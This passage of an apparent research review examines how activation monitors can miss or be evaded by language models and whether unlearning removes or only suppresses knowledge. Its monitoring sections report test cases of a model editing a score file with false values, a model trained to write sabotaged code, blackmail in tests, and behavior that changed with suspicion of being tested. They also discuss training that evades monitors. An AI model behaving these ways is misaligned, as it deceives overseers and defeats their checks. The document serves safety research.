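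Reading only the last token is riskier still. In Ramnauth and Scassellati's work, forbidden concepts faded there after the first few layers but stayed readable elsewhere. Sampling tokens at random can also miss a signal. In a test that tempts Opus 4.6 to blackmail an engineer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool detected the model's suspicion that it was being tested less often than the model openly wrote about it. The written remark took up little of a response of several thousand tokens, and the texts the tool produced did not mention a test even for tokens next to the remark. If a suspicion is readable at 20 of 4,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens misses all 20 about 78% of the time, even if nothing has been erased.

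### When erasure would be concealment

Erasure conceals information from a monitor only if three conditions hold: the model uses the information, a component removes it before the monitor reads it, and the removal exists because of the monitor. If only the first two hold, the monitor misses something important by accident, and moving the monitor to an earlier layer should help. If all three hold, the model might learn during training to remove the information before any layer the developers move the monitor to.

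There is good evidence for the first condition. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes a model's answer, and changing information that matters to safety also changes its behavior. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes another blackmail test, in which words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the Jacobian lens before Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written anything. The model normally never threatened blackmail, but it sometimes did when the researchers switched off the directions for these words. Its good behavior therefore depended partly on an unstated suspicion that the test was fake.

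Evidence for the second condition is incomplete. Some intermediate results become unreadable in later layers, and some components cancel the output of earlier ones, but no study has traced a result that the model used and a component then removed before a monitor could read it.

There is no evidence that the third condition holds in ordinary models. Researchers have found components that subtract earlier output, but the task of predicting text can explain them. The condition is possible in principle, since experiments have shown that models can be trained to evade activation monitors, although they can do so without erasing information.

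In several known cases of misbehavior, the traces remained readable. When Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system but edited a score file instead, "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false values. In a model that Anthropic had trained to write subtly sabotaged code, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" even on ordinary coding requests. But researchers can report only the cases they notice, so these examples do not show how often a model misbehaves without leaving a readable trace.

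To test the third condition, researchers would need to compare two models trained the same way, except that a monitor influenced the training of only one. If only that model develops a component that removes the signal, the monitor is the likely cause. Finding such a component without a comparison model would not be enough, since it might have developed without the monitor's influence.

### Reading more layers

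The most direct remedy for reading after removal is to read before it as well. In an ordinary transformer, a later subtraction cannot change the stream that a monitor has already read at an earlier layer. Consider a model with 80 layers and a stream of 8,192 numbers, stored at two bytes each:

$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes}$$

Storing activations from all 80 layers takes about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of 1,000 tokens. A prompt of 900,000 tokens would take about 1.2 terabytes, or about 15 gigabytes if only one layer were kept.

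A monitor can compute its score as the activations appear, without storing them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model. Investigators who need the activations later can recompute them by running the saved text through the same model, if the developer has kept the weights and settings.

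A linear probe on all layers can also subtract the stream at one layer from the stream at the next, which gives what the layer in between added. It could therefore respond to a result that lasted only a few layers, or to its deletion. Cunningham and colleagues did not test whether this is why their probe improved with more layers. The probe would still miss content that a layer's attention heads write and the MLP in the same layer removes. To detect that, a monitor would have to read the stream twice per layer.

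Separate probes at many layers create a different problem, because each adds its own false alarms. With ten independent probes that each raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless conversations, the share that triggers at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

With 80 such probes, it is about 55%. Probes in the same network are not independent, because they read largely the same stream, so the real figure for ten could be from 1% to 10%.

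Stricter thresholds bring the overall false-alarm rate back down, but they cause more misses. For the overall rate to stay at 1%, each of the ten independent probes can have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.1%. Suppose that harmless conversations have scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that harmful ones have a mean of 3 with the same spread. Lowering a probe's false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% then raises its miss rate from 25% to 54%. The other probes may catch some of the cases it misses, but they will catch few if erasure has removed the signal from most layers. A single probe trained on all layers together avoids the problem because it has only one threshold.

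Escalation makes false alarms less harmful, because a flagged conversation gets a second check instead of an immediate refusal. It doesn't help with misses, because Anthropic's second model never reads a conversation that the probe has scored as harmless, and the Gemini combination also accepts the probe's confident decisions. Sending a small random sample of unflagged conversations to the second model would at least show how often the probe misses something that the text reveals.

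A monitor can also use the key-value cache, where a later subtraction leaves earlier entries intact. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each response, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude assesses the safety of the conversation it just had. The conversation is already in the cache, so this takes little extra compute. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger text classifier had classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

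Self-assessment gives the model access to every layer's keys and values at every earlier token. But the result depends on what the model writes, so self-assessment is a weaker check on a model that might hide something. Its published error rates also cover only misuse by users, and were measured against another classifier.

### Checking whether the model uses a signal

When a monitor raises an alarm, a causal check can show whether the model relies on the signal or the signal is a leftover or a rejected guess. In one check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Opus 4.6 complete a rhyme that it planned to end with "rabbit". They edited the text translation of the model's activations to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the stream. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a signal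 is unused, because the edit may have been made at the wrong layer or the same information may also have been at other tokens.

In another test, a prompt asked for an odd number, but the system instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the translated text at a single token made odd answers more common, and worked better than adding a random vector. The edit did not name the answer it produced, so this is better evidence that the translation captured something the model was using.

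Causal checks take too much compute to run on every conversation. If a check takes ten reruns, each using as much compute as the original conversation, then checking the 5.5% of traffic that Anthropic's probe escalates would add 55% to the compute needed to run the model. Checking only the 0.05% marked for refusal would add 0.5%. The checks also start from something the monitor has flagged, so they can reveal false alarms but not misses.

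Researchers can test for erasure directly by blocking the path to a suspected eraser, as Janiak and colleagues did in GELU-4L, and checking whether the monitor's score rises at later layers. Self-repair could hide the effect.

### Testing monitors with planted information

Developers can measure a monitor's misses by giving a model information it has to use, then checking whether the monitor finds it. Prompts with a hidden intermediate step, like the sum of 4 and 17, are suitable because the model's answer shows whether it completed the step. Developers can vary the layer the monitor reads, the length of the prompt and the number of tokens between the step and the reading. If detection fails only after a certain layer, they know where to look for a component that removes the result.

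The number of planted cases in a test limits how low a miss rate the test can establish. If a monitor detects all of 300 independent planted cases, developers can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of cases of that kind, because a monitor that missed 1% would pass such a test only about 5% of the time. If it detects all of 30 cases, they can be about 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 10%.

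Planted goals are a more realistic test than planted sums. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to investigate the Haiku 3.5 model with the reward-model goal. The agent could discover the goal with the text translator, without access to the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not reliably help. They found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea behind those habits.

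However, the researchers had initialized the translator from the misbehaving model itself, so it may have inherited some of that model's knowledge. They think this is how the translator could name research that its own training texts never mentioned. The test also used a deliberately installed goal, and a goal that arose by accident in ordinary training might have a less distinct representation.

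### Keeping monitors out of training

All of these tests become invalid if developers train a model to lower the monitor's score. Such training rewards good behavior, but it also rewards any change that makes bad behavior harder for the monitor to detect, so a falling score would not show which had happened. Anthropic reports that training can shape what appears in the Jacobian lens, so this kind of training could affect its readings too.

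Leaving the monitor's score out of the reward is the main protection, but the score can still enter training indirectly. Developers might discard training examples that set off the monitor, or release the version of a model that triggers the fewest alarms. Choosing one version out of eight is a much weaker influence than using the score throughout training, because it conveys at most three bits of information ($\log_2 8 = 3$). But the influence accumulates if developers repeat such choices or train each new model on conversations the monitor has already filtered.

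A developer can keep a second monitor that reads different layers and is never used in training decisions. If the first monitor raises fewer alarms over time but the second does not, the model may have become harder for the first to read without behaving better. This comparison works only if the two monitors rely on different traces. If both read the same direction in the residual stream, both would fail once the model stopped using that direction.

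## What unlearning changes inside a model

Monitors read a model's activations, whereas unlearning changes its weights. Developers usually work with two collections of text: the forget set, and a retain set that represents everything the model should keep. Most methods fine-tune the model to minimize a sum of two terms,

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. The retain term usually continues ordinary training on the retain set or penalizes changes in the model's predictions there. The methods differ mainly in the forget term.

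*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on unlearning in language models, sorts methods by whether their designers intend to remove knowledge from the weights or only to keep it out of the answers, accepting that the model may still hold it.

### Pushing probabilities down

Ordinary training makes each next token of a text more likely. Gradient ascent reverses this on the forget set. For a prompt $x$ with the answer $y$, it minimizes

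$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer. The logarithm has no lower limit, so lowering a probability from 1% to 0.1% counts as much as lowering it from 100% to 10%. Training therefore keeps pushing long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and this can ruin its other abilities. Gradient ascent also treats all tokens in the answer alike, so it makes the model worse at common phrases such as "was born in" as well as at the birth date that follows.

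Negative preference optimization (NPO) reduces the push as it succeeds. Its loss compares the model with the original, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Let $r$ be the example's current probability divided by its original probability. The loss for one example simplifies to $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + r^\beta)$, and its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. With $\beta = 1$, this factor is 1 at the start, 0.18 when the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and 0.02 when it has fallen to a hundredth.

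Task arithmetic changes the weights directly. Developers fine-tune a copy of the model on the forget set, calculate how its weights moved, and subtract a multiple of that movement from the original weights. Like erasure in the residual stream, this method estimates a contribution and adds its negative. But extra training on a text may not move the weights in the same direction as first learning it did.

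### Steering the model elsewhere

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the hidden states, the vectors in the residual stream after a given layer. Its two terms are

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x_f) - cu \rVert^2 \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x_r) - h_{\text{ref}}(x_r) \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at a chosen layer, $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's state there, and $x_f$ and $x_r$ are texts from the forget and retain sets. The direction $u$ is random but fixed throughout training, and $c$ sets the length of the target. On hazardous text the model should therefore produce the same meaningless vector every time, and on other text its states should stay as they were.

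Other methods train the model to reply "I don't know" or to give a plausible wrong answer. Knowledge editing, which researchers developed to update outdated facts, changes selected weights so that the model gives a new answer to a question.

| Method | What it asks of the model | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, NPO | Make the forget set less likely | Removal |
| Task arithmetic | Undo the weight changes that the forget set causes | Removal |
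| RMU | Turn hidden states on the forget set into noise | Suppression |
| Training on refusals | Decline to answer | Suppression |
| Training on wrong answers | Give a false answer | Suppression |
| Knowledge editing | Give a new answer | Overwriting |

The last row adds a category for overwriting, which Ren and colleagues' scheme lacks. A new answer overwrites the old one if it replaces it in the weights, but only suppresses it if both remain there. These cases are hard to tell apart in models, and psychologists have the same trouble with people.

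### Signs that the knowledge is still there

Unlearning methods often fail to remove the knowledge they target. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment with three groups of questions about invented authors: those the model had to forget, those it had to retain, and those it had never seen. At first, the model's hidden states were similar for all three groups. Unlearning then moved the states for the forgotten questions far from those for both other groups. If it had removed the knowledge, they should have resembled the states for unseen questions, so the model still recognized the forgotten ones. The model also did worse on an ordinary question when the prompt included a forgotten one. Ren and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent teaches a model to treat the forget set as a signal to act ignorant.

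Much of the change seems to happen late in the network. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares hidden states for the same input before and after unlearning. Their cosine similarity stays very high for the first two thirds of the layers and then drops sharply. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports something similar for classifiers. Unlearning mainly changed the weights of the last layer, and new linear probes on the layers below could still identify the forgotten classes.

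The probe result is stronger evidence than the cosines because high similarity doesn't rule out the loss of a particular fact. If a fact accounts for 1% of a hidden state's squared length, removing it completely still leaves a cosine of $\sqrt{0.99} \approx 0.995$ with the original. A model's failure to output a fact doesn't show that the fact is gone, either. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes this point formally by dividing a model into a backbone, which produces the hidden states, and a decoder, which turns them into output. The decoder can be insensitive to a concept no matter how much information the hidden states contain about it.

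Edited models can also return to an old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, tested seven editing methods on Llama 3 8B. The edited models gave the new answer in 95% to 100% of cases when asked directly, but gave the old answer in 35% to 73% of cases when a Wikipedia summary about the old answer came before the question. The rate of old answers is probably lower for edits in general, because the researchers chose test cases that showed this problem.

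Xie and colleagues then looked at where the old answer came from. The MLPs tended to make it less likely, but some attention heads in later layers wrote it back into the residual stream at the last token. They found similar heads in models that had undergone unlearning. This suggests the edit left part of the old association in the weights. However, the added text was about the old answer, so the heads may partly have copied it from the prompt.

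### Noise on top of knowledge

RMU changes a model differently. In 2024, researchers compared Zephyr 7B, an open model, before and after RMU had targeted its knowledge of hazardous biology and cybersecurity. On hazardous prompts, the hidden states changed abruptly at the layer where RMU acts, and became much longer. The model was adding a large, meaningless vector to its residual stream, and its answers became gibberish.

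When the researchers cancelled this vector, the model wrote coherent text again. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, it regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on biology questions and 45% of what it had lost on cybersecurity questions. The researchers suspected that the remaining loss came from MLP neurons that had once contributed useful information and now wrote noise, but their preliminary tests were inconclusive. This was early, informal work on a single model.

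Adding noise, unlike erasure, leaves the knowledge in place. Suppose the useful content of a stream has length 10 and RMU adds a vector of length 100 at right angles to it. When the next component rescales the stream, the useful content makes up only about a tenth of the stream's length. The content becomes usable again when the noise is removed.

RMU's objective requires more than this. If every hidden state on the forget set reached the target exactly, the forgotten prompts would be indistinguishable at that layer. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) gives the example of a model that should forget the occupations of an author's father and mother. If the states collapsed completely, later layers would have to treat questions about either parent alike. The paper proposes the milder aim of making the final layer's states statistically independent of the correct next token. The model could then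 still give a different false occupation for each parent.

Later work has mostly varied the target. A target of fixed length works poorly in deeper layers, where hidden states are longer, so one variant scales the target to each state's original length. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) finds that the choice of target vector affects the model's other behaviors and capabilities. It also describes replacing the random target with a direction associated with refusal, so that the model declines to answer instead of writing gibberish. None of these changes is by itself evidence that the knowledge has been removed from the weights.

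### Unlearning where the answer forms

Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, look for the point at which a model determines its answer. They used TOFU, a benchmark with 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the full set, and another, the "oracle", on all but the 5% that made up the forget set. The oracle still predicted 61% of the tokens in the forget set's answers, presumably because many of them are ordinary words. When the researchers replaced the oracle's hidden state at the last token with the state from the fully trained copy and let the oracle finish the computation, it predicted every token correctly.

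A replacement at the last layer would nearly always work, because hardly any computation remains. Replacements at intermediate layers are more informative. They also worked, and the earliest layer from which they worked consistently varied widely between inputs. The model forms the answer up to that layer, and the later layers only turn it into a word, which a model can do without knowing the fact. Kim and colleagues therefore want unlearning to change the layers that form the answer and leave the later ones alone.

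Their method, TULIP, works in three steps:

1. It applies the logit lens to every layer and finds the earliest one from which the forgotten token stays at the top of the list.
2. At that layer, it trains the hidden state to be at right angles to the token's direction in the unembedding matrix. The loss is the squared cosine between the two.
3. It keeps the hidden states on the retain set close to their original values at every layer.

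TOFU's "forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's answers with the oracle's. A value near zero means the two clearly differ, but a high value means only that the test found no clear difference. The table gives averages over three runs with Llama 3.1 8B and the 5% forget set. The last column shows forget quality after rounding the weights to 4 bits, which can bring back unlearned knowledge.

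| Method | Forget quality | Utility on other questions | Forget quality at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| NPO | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| LUNAR (steers toward refusal) | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| TULIP | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.30 |

TULIP did best before rounding the weights, but at 4 bits it scored lower than both LUNAR and RMU. Kim and colleagues suspect that a change along one direction is too narrow to survive such coarse rounding. RMU's score rose, so rounding does not affect all methods the same way. TULIP held up with 8-bit weights and with reworded questions.

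TULIP lowered Zephyr 7B's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 64.7% to 37.0%, while RMU lowered it to 45.2%. Guessing would give 25%, so some knowledge probably remained after TULIP. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 58.9% to 52.8%, so the model lost other knowledge too. On the cybersecurity questions, TULIP lowered accuracy to 26.7%, close to chance, with almost no loss of general knowledge.

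The choice of layer seems to matter. When Kim and colleagues applied RMU at TULIP's layers, RMU's forget quality rose from 0.09 to 0.39, though this result comes from a single run. But TULIP's loss blocks only one linear direction per token, and a model could keep the answer in a different format. None of these tests involved training new probes on the unlearned model to look for the answer.

### Weakening the representation of a person

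It is harder to make a model forget a person than a single answer, because aliases, relatives and achievements can all lead back to the name. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) record MLP activations on prompts about a real person and on prompts about other people. The difference between the average activations on the two sets of prompts is a direction they call the person's signature. A small added module weakens the part of the hidden state along this direction whenever that part is unusually large, and leaves the rest unchanged.

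This module comes close to erasure as defined earlier, since it reads a signal and reduces it, but it is temporary. The researchers use its output to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that learns to behave the same way without the module. Ren and colleagues argue that adapters in general can't truly erase what the original weights hold, because they leave those weights unchanged.

Mahmood and colleagues measured how often replies named the person and how much probability the model gave to related words in its first ten tokens. They divide the second measure by its value before unlearning, so 1 means no change.

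| Model | Replies naming the person | Probability of related words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 1.1% | 0.05 |
| Llama 3B | 0% | 3.06 |
| Qwen 8B | 3.3% | 11.03 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.5% | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek 3B | 45.6% | 15.39 |

In Llama 3B, the person's name disappeared from the replies, but related words became three times as likely. Counting names would miss this failure. The researchers treat the likelihood of related words as a proxy for what is active inside the model, but it comes from the output probabilities. Their hidden-state measurements are more direct. In Llama 3.1 8B, hidden states shifted 5.9 times as much on prompts about the person as on unrelated prompts. This shows that the change was selective, but not that the information is gone.

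Mahmood and colleagues also tried to bring out the forgotten information with indirect questions, translations and prompts that avoided the name. This succeeded 63.9% of the time before unlearning and 20.2% afterwards, though simple questions in other languages still worked about a third of the time. They claim that unlearning weakened the representation, not that it deleted it. Forgetting one musician could also suppress knowledge of others. They tested only compressed models of up to 32 billion parameters.

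Such side effects are common because models represent related things in overlapping ways. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) reports that removing standard sparse-autoencoder features harms knowledge the model should keep almost as much as knowledge it should forget, and trains more selective features instead. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares models using the same data and unlearning methods. Models whose representations overlapped less suffered less collateral damage with all three methods.

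### Never learning the material

Filtering material out of the training data avoids having to remove it from the model later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing text related to hazardous biology. The filter that used the least compute flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. A more careful version passed those documents to a small classifier, which took 0.83% of the compute used to train the model. Filtering did not reduce the models' general abilities.

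Researchers measure durability by fine-tuning a model on the missing material and counting how much training it needs to relearn it. Models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of such training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. However, they could still use hazardous information in the prompt, because filtering changes what the weights store and does not limit what a user can put in the key-value cache.

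Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. An unfiltered model could match the medical-text performance of their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with about 1/7,000 of the training compute, compared with about 1/30 when they filtered whole documents. When they trained further on medical text, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as the RMU model did. The RMU model's prediction loss fell steeply almost as soon as this training began, which fits the finding that much of RMU's effect comes from adding noise to knowledge the model still has.

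Rathi and Radford also found that linear probes could distinguish medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in unfiltered ones. The probes were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A model can represent a topic without having learned much about it, so detecting the topic with a probe is poor evidence that unlearning failed.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) proposes a way to contain the effects of documents that filters miss. During training, text labeled as biology can update only certain neurons and attention heads, which the developers set to zero at the end. Unlabeled biology text tends to update the same parts. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, catching up on biology took 92 million tokens, compared with 85 to 92 million after filtering and 13 million after RMU. The method needed 6% more compute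 to reach the same general performance.

The latest comparison combines filtering with gradient ascent. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data, then took one gradient-ascent step on the most medical of them after every 50 ordinary training steps. They counted how many tokens of medical articles each model needed to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. With about one billion parameters, the results were:

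| Training | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during training | 2.09 million |

Relearning took about 20 times as much training after gradient ascent as after filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what the model had trained on. When the model was tested on medical questions rather than articles, gradient ascent had lost its advantage over token filtering by the end of the extra training. Glarou and Jaggi don't know whether their model holds less medical knowledge or arranges it in a way that slows relearning.

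The token counts for document filtering range from 0.1 million to more than 300 million across studies. The studies used models of different sizes and different end points, such as matching an unfiltered model's predictions of medical articles or answering questions about hazardous biology. Only the ratios within a study are therefore informative. In the two studies that compare filtering with RMU on otherwise unfiltered models, filtering was more durable by a factor of 1.5 to 13, depending on the type of filter.

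Filtering also seems to work outside language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that models of up to 3 billion parameters became worse at modeling viral proteins when their training data contained none, but no worse at modeling other proteins. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that missing information does not guarantee slow relearning, because relearning speed also depends on how a model's weights express what it computes.

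A developer has to choose what to filter out before training begins. If someone asks for a deletion later, the equivalent is to retrain the model from scratch without that material. Fine-tuning takes far less compute, which is why developers keep trying to make unlearning work.

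## How an audit can tell deletion from suppression

After a developer edits a model to make it forget something, someone has to check whether the edit removed the knowledge or only hid it. The usual checks are weak because they mainly measure whether the model has stopped expressing the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in the standard benchmarks. It also reviewed unlearning methods up to mid-2026 and found none that matched a model retrained without the data to be forgotten.

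Auditors have five main tests, which the table lists roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What goes in | What the auditor measures | Counterpart in memory research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied questions | Many wordings of each question | How many forgotten facts come out | Recall with a new cue |
| Probes | Hidden states and labeled examples | Whether a new classifier can read the content | Classifiers trained on brain scans |
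| Restoration | Internal features of the original model | Whether the old answers return | None |
| Relearning | The forgotten material or related text | How much training brings the knowledge back | Savings |
| Comparison with retraining | Models trained without the forget set | Differences in answers and hidden states | None |

### Asking in different ways

An auditor who averages results across question wordings can underestimate how much a model retains. If ten wordings each bring out a different 10% of the supposedly forgotten facts, the average is 10%, but the model has revealed all of them. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) therefore scores forgetting by the worst case across direct, indirect and reversed questions.

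*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more targeted version. It identifies the words in a prompt that the model relied on to answer correctly before unlearning, then emphasizes those words when prompting the unlearned model. Only the emphasis changes, so if the answer returns, it must have been in the model or in the prompt.

Psychologists do much the same when they test memory for "paint" with the new cue "brush – p" instead of "statue". The new cue must not give the answer away, so an auditor should put the same questions to a model that never saw the facts. If no wording elicits the answer, the auditor knows only that the model doesn't give it in response to the questions tried. A model that still holds the facts but refuses to discuss the whole topic would produce the same result.

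### Probing the hidden states

For the second test, the auditor trains a new probe on the unlearned model's hidden states. A probe that beats chance doesn't prove that the knowledge is still there, because a probe can also identify a class the model was never trained on. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, the researchers trained image classifiers from scratch on every class except one, then trained linear probes on the hidden states with examples of all the classes. The probes identified the missing class 77% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images in ten classes, and 85% of the time on the 100-class version.

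These networks were trained without any examples of the missing class. They had learned to detect shapes and textures from the other classes, and a probe could use those features to separate the missing class. On the 100-class version, the probe scored higher than the 75% it reached on the original model.

*Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) measures how far a probe's score exceeds its score on a retrained model. Training on random labels left an excess of 15 percentage points in the CIFAR-10 experiment, while a method based on gradient ascent ended up 10 points below the retrained model. A score below that baseline may mean that the method also damaged features the network would have learned anyway, so a lower score is not necessarily better.

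To test whether information about a class remains, a probe also needs labeled examples of that class in its training data. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replaced the output layer of each unlearned classifier and trained the new one only on the retain set. Every method then scored about zero on the forgotten class, including one that had barely changed the model's behavior. This is expected, since an output layer trained without examples of a class doesn't learn to predict it.

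### A signal that recall hardly needs

A probe can also lose its signal while the model keeps the knowledge. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, studied text that the small language model Pythia-70M can recite, such as the opening of the MIT software license. They paired each of seven memorized texts with a paraphrase in the same style, which the model had not memorized. They trained a linear probe on six pairs and tested it on the seventh. Because the seventh text was not in the probe's training data, the probe had to rely on something that memorized texts have in common.

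Two unmemorized paraphrases also differ from each other, so Rupa and Andy subtracted the accuracy of a probe trained to tell such paraphrases apart. The remaining gap was 0.64 after the fourth of the model's six layers. They then removed the probe's direction $w$, a vector of length 1, from the stream at that layer:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

The gap there fell to 0.16. Averaged over all layers, it fell from 0.32 to 0.19, about the same as in an untrained network. But the model still recited the memorized texts. Their log-probability fell by 0.05 to 0.12 per token, so a typical token became only 5% to 11% less likely.

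Later layers partly rebuilt the signal, which may explain some of this. The probe had also learned to tell memorized from unmemorized text, not to read out the words of the license, so it may have detected something like familiarity, which a model doesn't need in order to recite. An auditor who relied on this probe would have seen most of the signal disappear from a model that could still produce the text. A probe that finds nothing therefore doesn't prove deletion, and information may also be stored in a form that no linear probe can read.

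Probes can also fail when developers train models against them. Rupa and Andy trained Pythia-70M to make memorized and unmemorized texts look alike along the probe's direction. A new probe at the last layer then misclassified every text it had not seen. Reversing each answer makes the probe right every time, so an auditor would be wrong to take its accuracy of zero as complete erasure.

They recommend reporting the accuracy or one minus the accuracy, whichever is higher. With only seven texts, however, random guessing would average 0.66 on this score, so the auditor should compare the probe's score with those of probes trained on shuffled labels, not with 0.5.

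### Whether a readable trace is usable knowledge

Even if a probe finds a trace of the information, the model may be unable to use it. In the clearest example, the classifiers trained without one of the classes never predicted that class, although a probe could identify it from their hidden states.

Rupa and Andy found the same separation in a small transformer that had memorized nine secrets. They trained it to imitate a second network that had never memorized them. Its probability of producing a secret fell from 0.98 to 0.00003, yet a probe could still recognize the memorized prompts with 0.92 accuracy, compared with 0.66 in the second network. The two networks therefore still differed, but the probe does not show whether the difference was the secret itself or only a sign that the prompt had once been special.

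Rupa and Andy's results for published unlearning methods on Pythia-70M are harder to interpret. After four such methods, probes at the last layer scored between 0.86 and 0.93, compared with 0.93 before unlearning. But when they shuffled the labels, the best score across five layers reached 0.93 about 5% of the time. With so few texts, high scores are weak evidence that a trace survived.

How a model learned the information may also matter. A probe trained on text that Pythia-70M had memorized during its original training did no better than chance on a secret added by fine-tuning. Many unlearning benchmarks use facts added by fine-tuning, so their results may not apply to what a model learned in its original training.

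To show that a trace is usable, an auditor has to get the model to use it.

### Restoring the old features

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried to do this by steering the model's internal features. They used a vision transformer that had learned from a large image collection, ImageNet-21K, before they fine-tuned it to sort pictures into ten classes. They did this with CIFAR-10, where the model then had to forget birds, and with ImageNette, where it had to forget gas pumps. The test has four steps:

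1. Train a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and select the features that respond to the forgotten class.
2. Run the same picture through the original and the unlearned model.
3. Change the selected features in the unlearned model, using their values in the original.
4. Let the remaining layers finish and check whether the model names the forgotten class.

If a feature has the value $u$ in the unlearned model and $o$ in the original, its new value is

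$$u + \alpha\,(o - u)$$

where $\alpha = 1$ would copy the original value. Jang and colleagues used $\alpha = 10$ to amplify the effect. If a feature is 2 in the original model and 0.5 in the unlearned one, its new value is 0.5 + 10 × 1.5 = 15.5.

They tested 12 methods, including retraining. For six of these methods, the table shows how often the model named the forgotten class after steering. Each range runs from the least successful of three layers to the most successful.

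| Method | Birds, before | Birds, after | Gas pumps, before | Gas pumps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the pretrained checkpoint | 0% | 96–100% | 0% | 43–99% |
| Random labels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4–100% |
| SalUn | 0% | 63–96% | 0% | 33–100% |
| SSD | 1% | 2–48% | 0% | 14–39% |
| Bad-T | 10% | 0–1% | 0% | 1–7% |
| EU-K | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress the class. But steering brought the missing class back almost every time even in the retrained model (first row), which had started from the ImageNet-21K checkpoint and then learned only the nine classes it was supposed to keep. They explain that the model had already learned features for birds before fine-tuning, and leaving birds out of the fine-tuning data does not remove those features.

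This explanation makes sense if the aim was to remove everything the model knew about birds. Retraining would then have to start from random weights, with no birds in any of the data. But if the aim was to remove only the influence of the bird pictures in the fine-tuning set, the retrained model succeeded by definition, because it never saw them, and the failure indicated by restoration is false.

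Subtracting the retrained model's score, as with probes, helps only a little. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model already scores at least 96%, so even a poor method can't score much higher. At one ImageNette layer, the model trained on random labels recovered only 4%, compared with 43% for the retrained model.

The test also gives the unlearned model feature values from the original network, which has already recognized the bird. A high score therefore shows that the unlearned model's later layers can turn bird features into the answer "bird", but not that its earlier layers still detect birds. Pretraining also can't easily explain why the retrained model linked these features to an output it was never given an example of. Perhaps the tenfold amplification pushed the hidden state so far from the other nine classes that "bird" was the only answer left.

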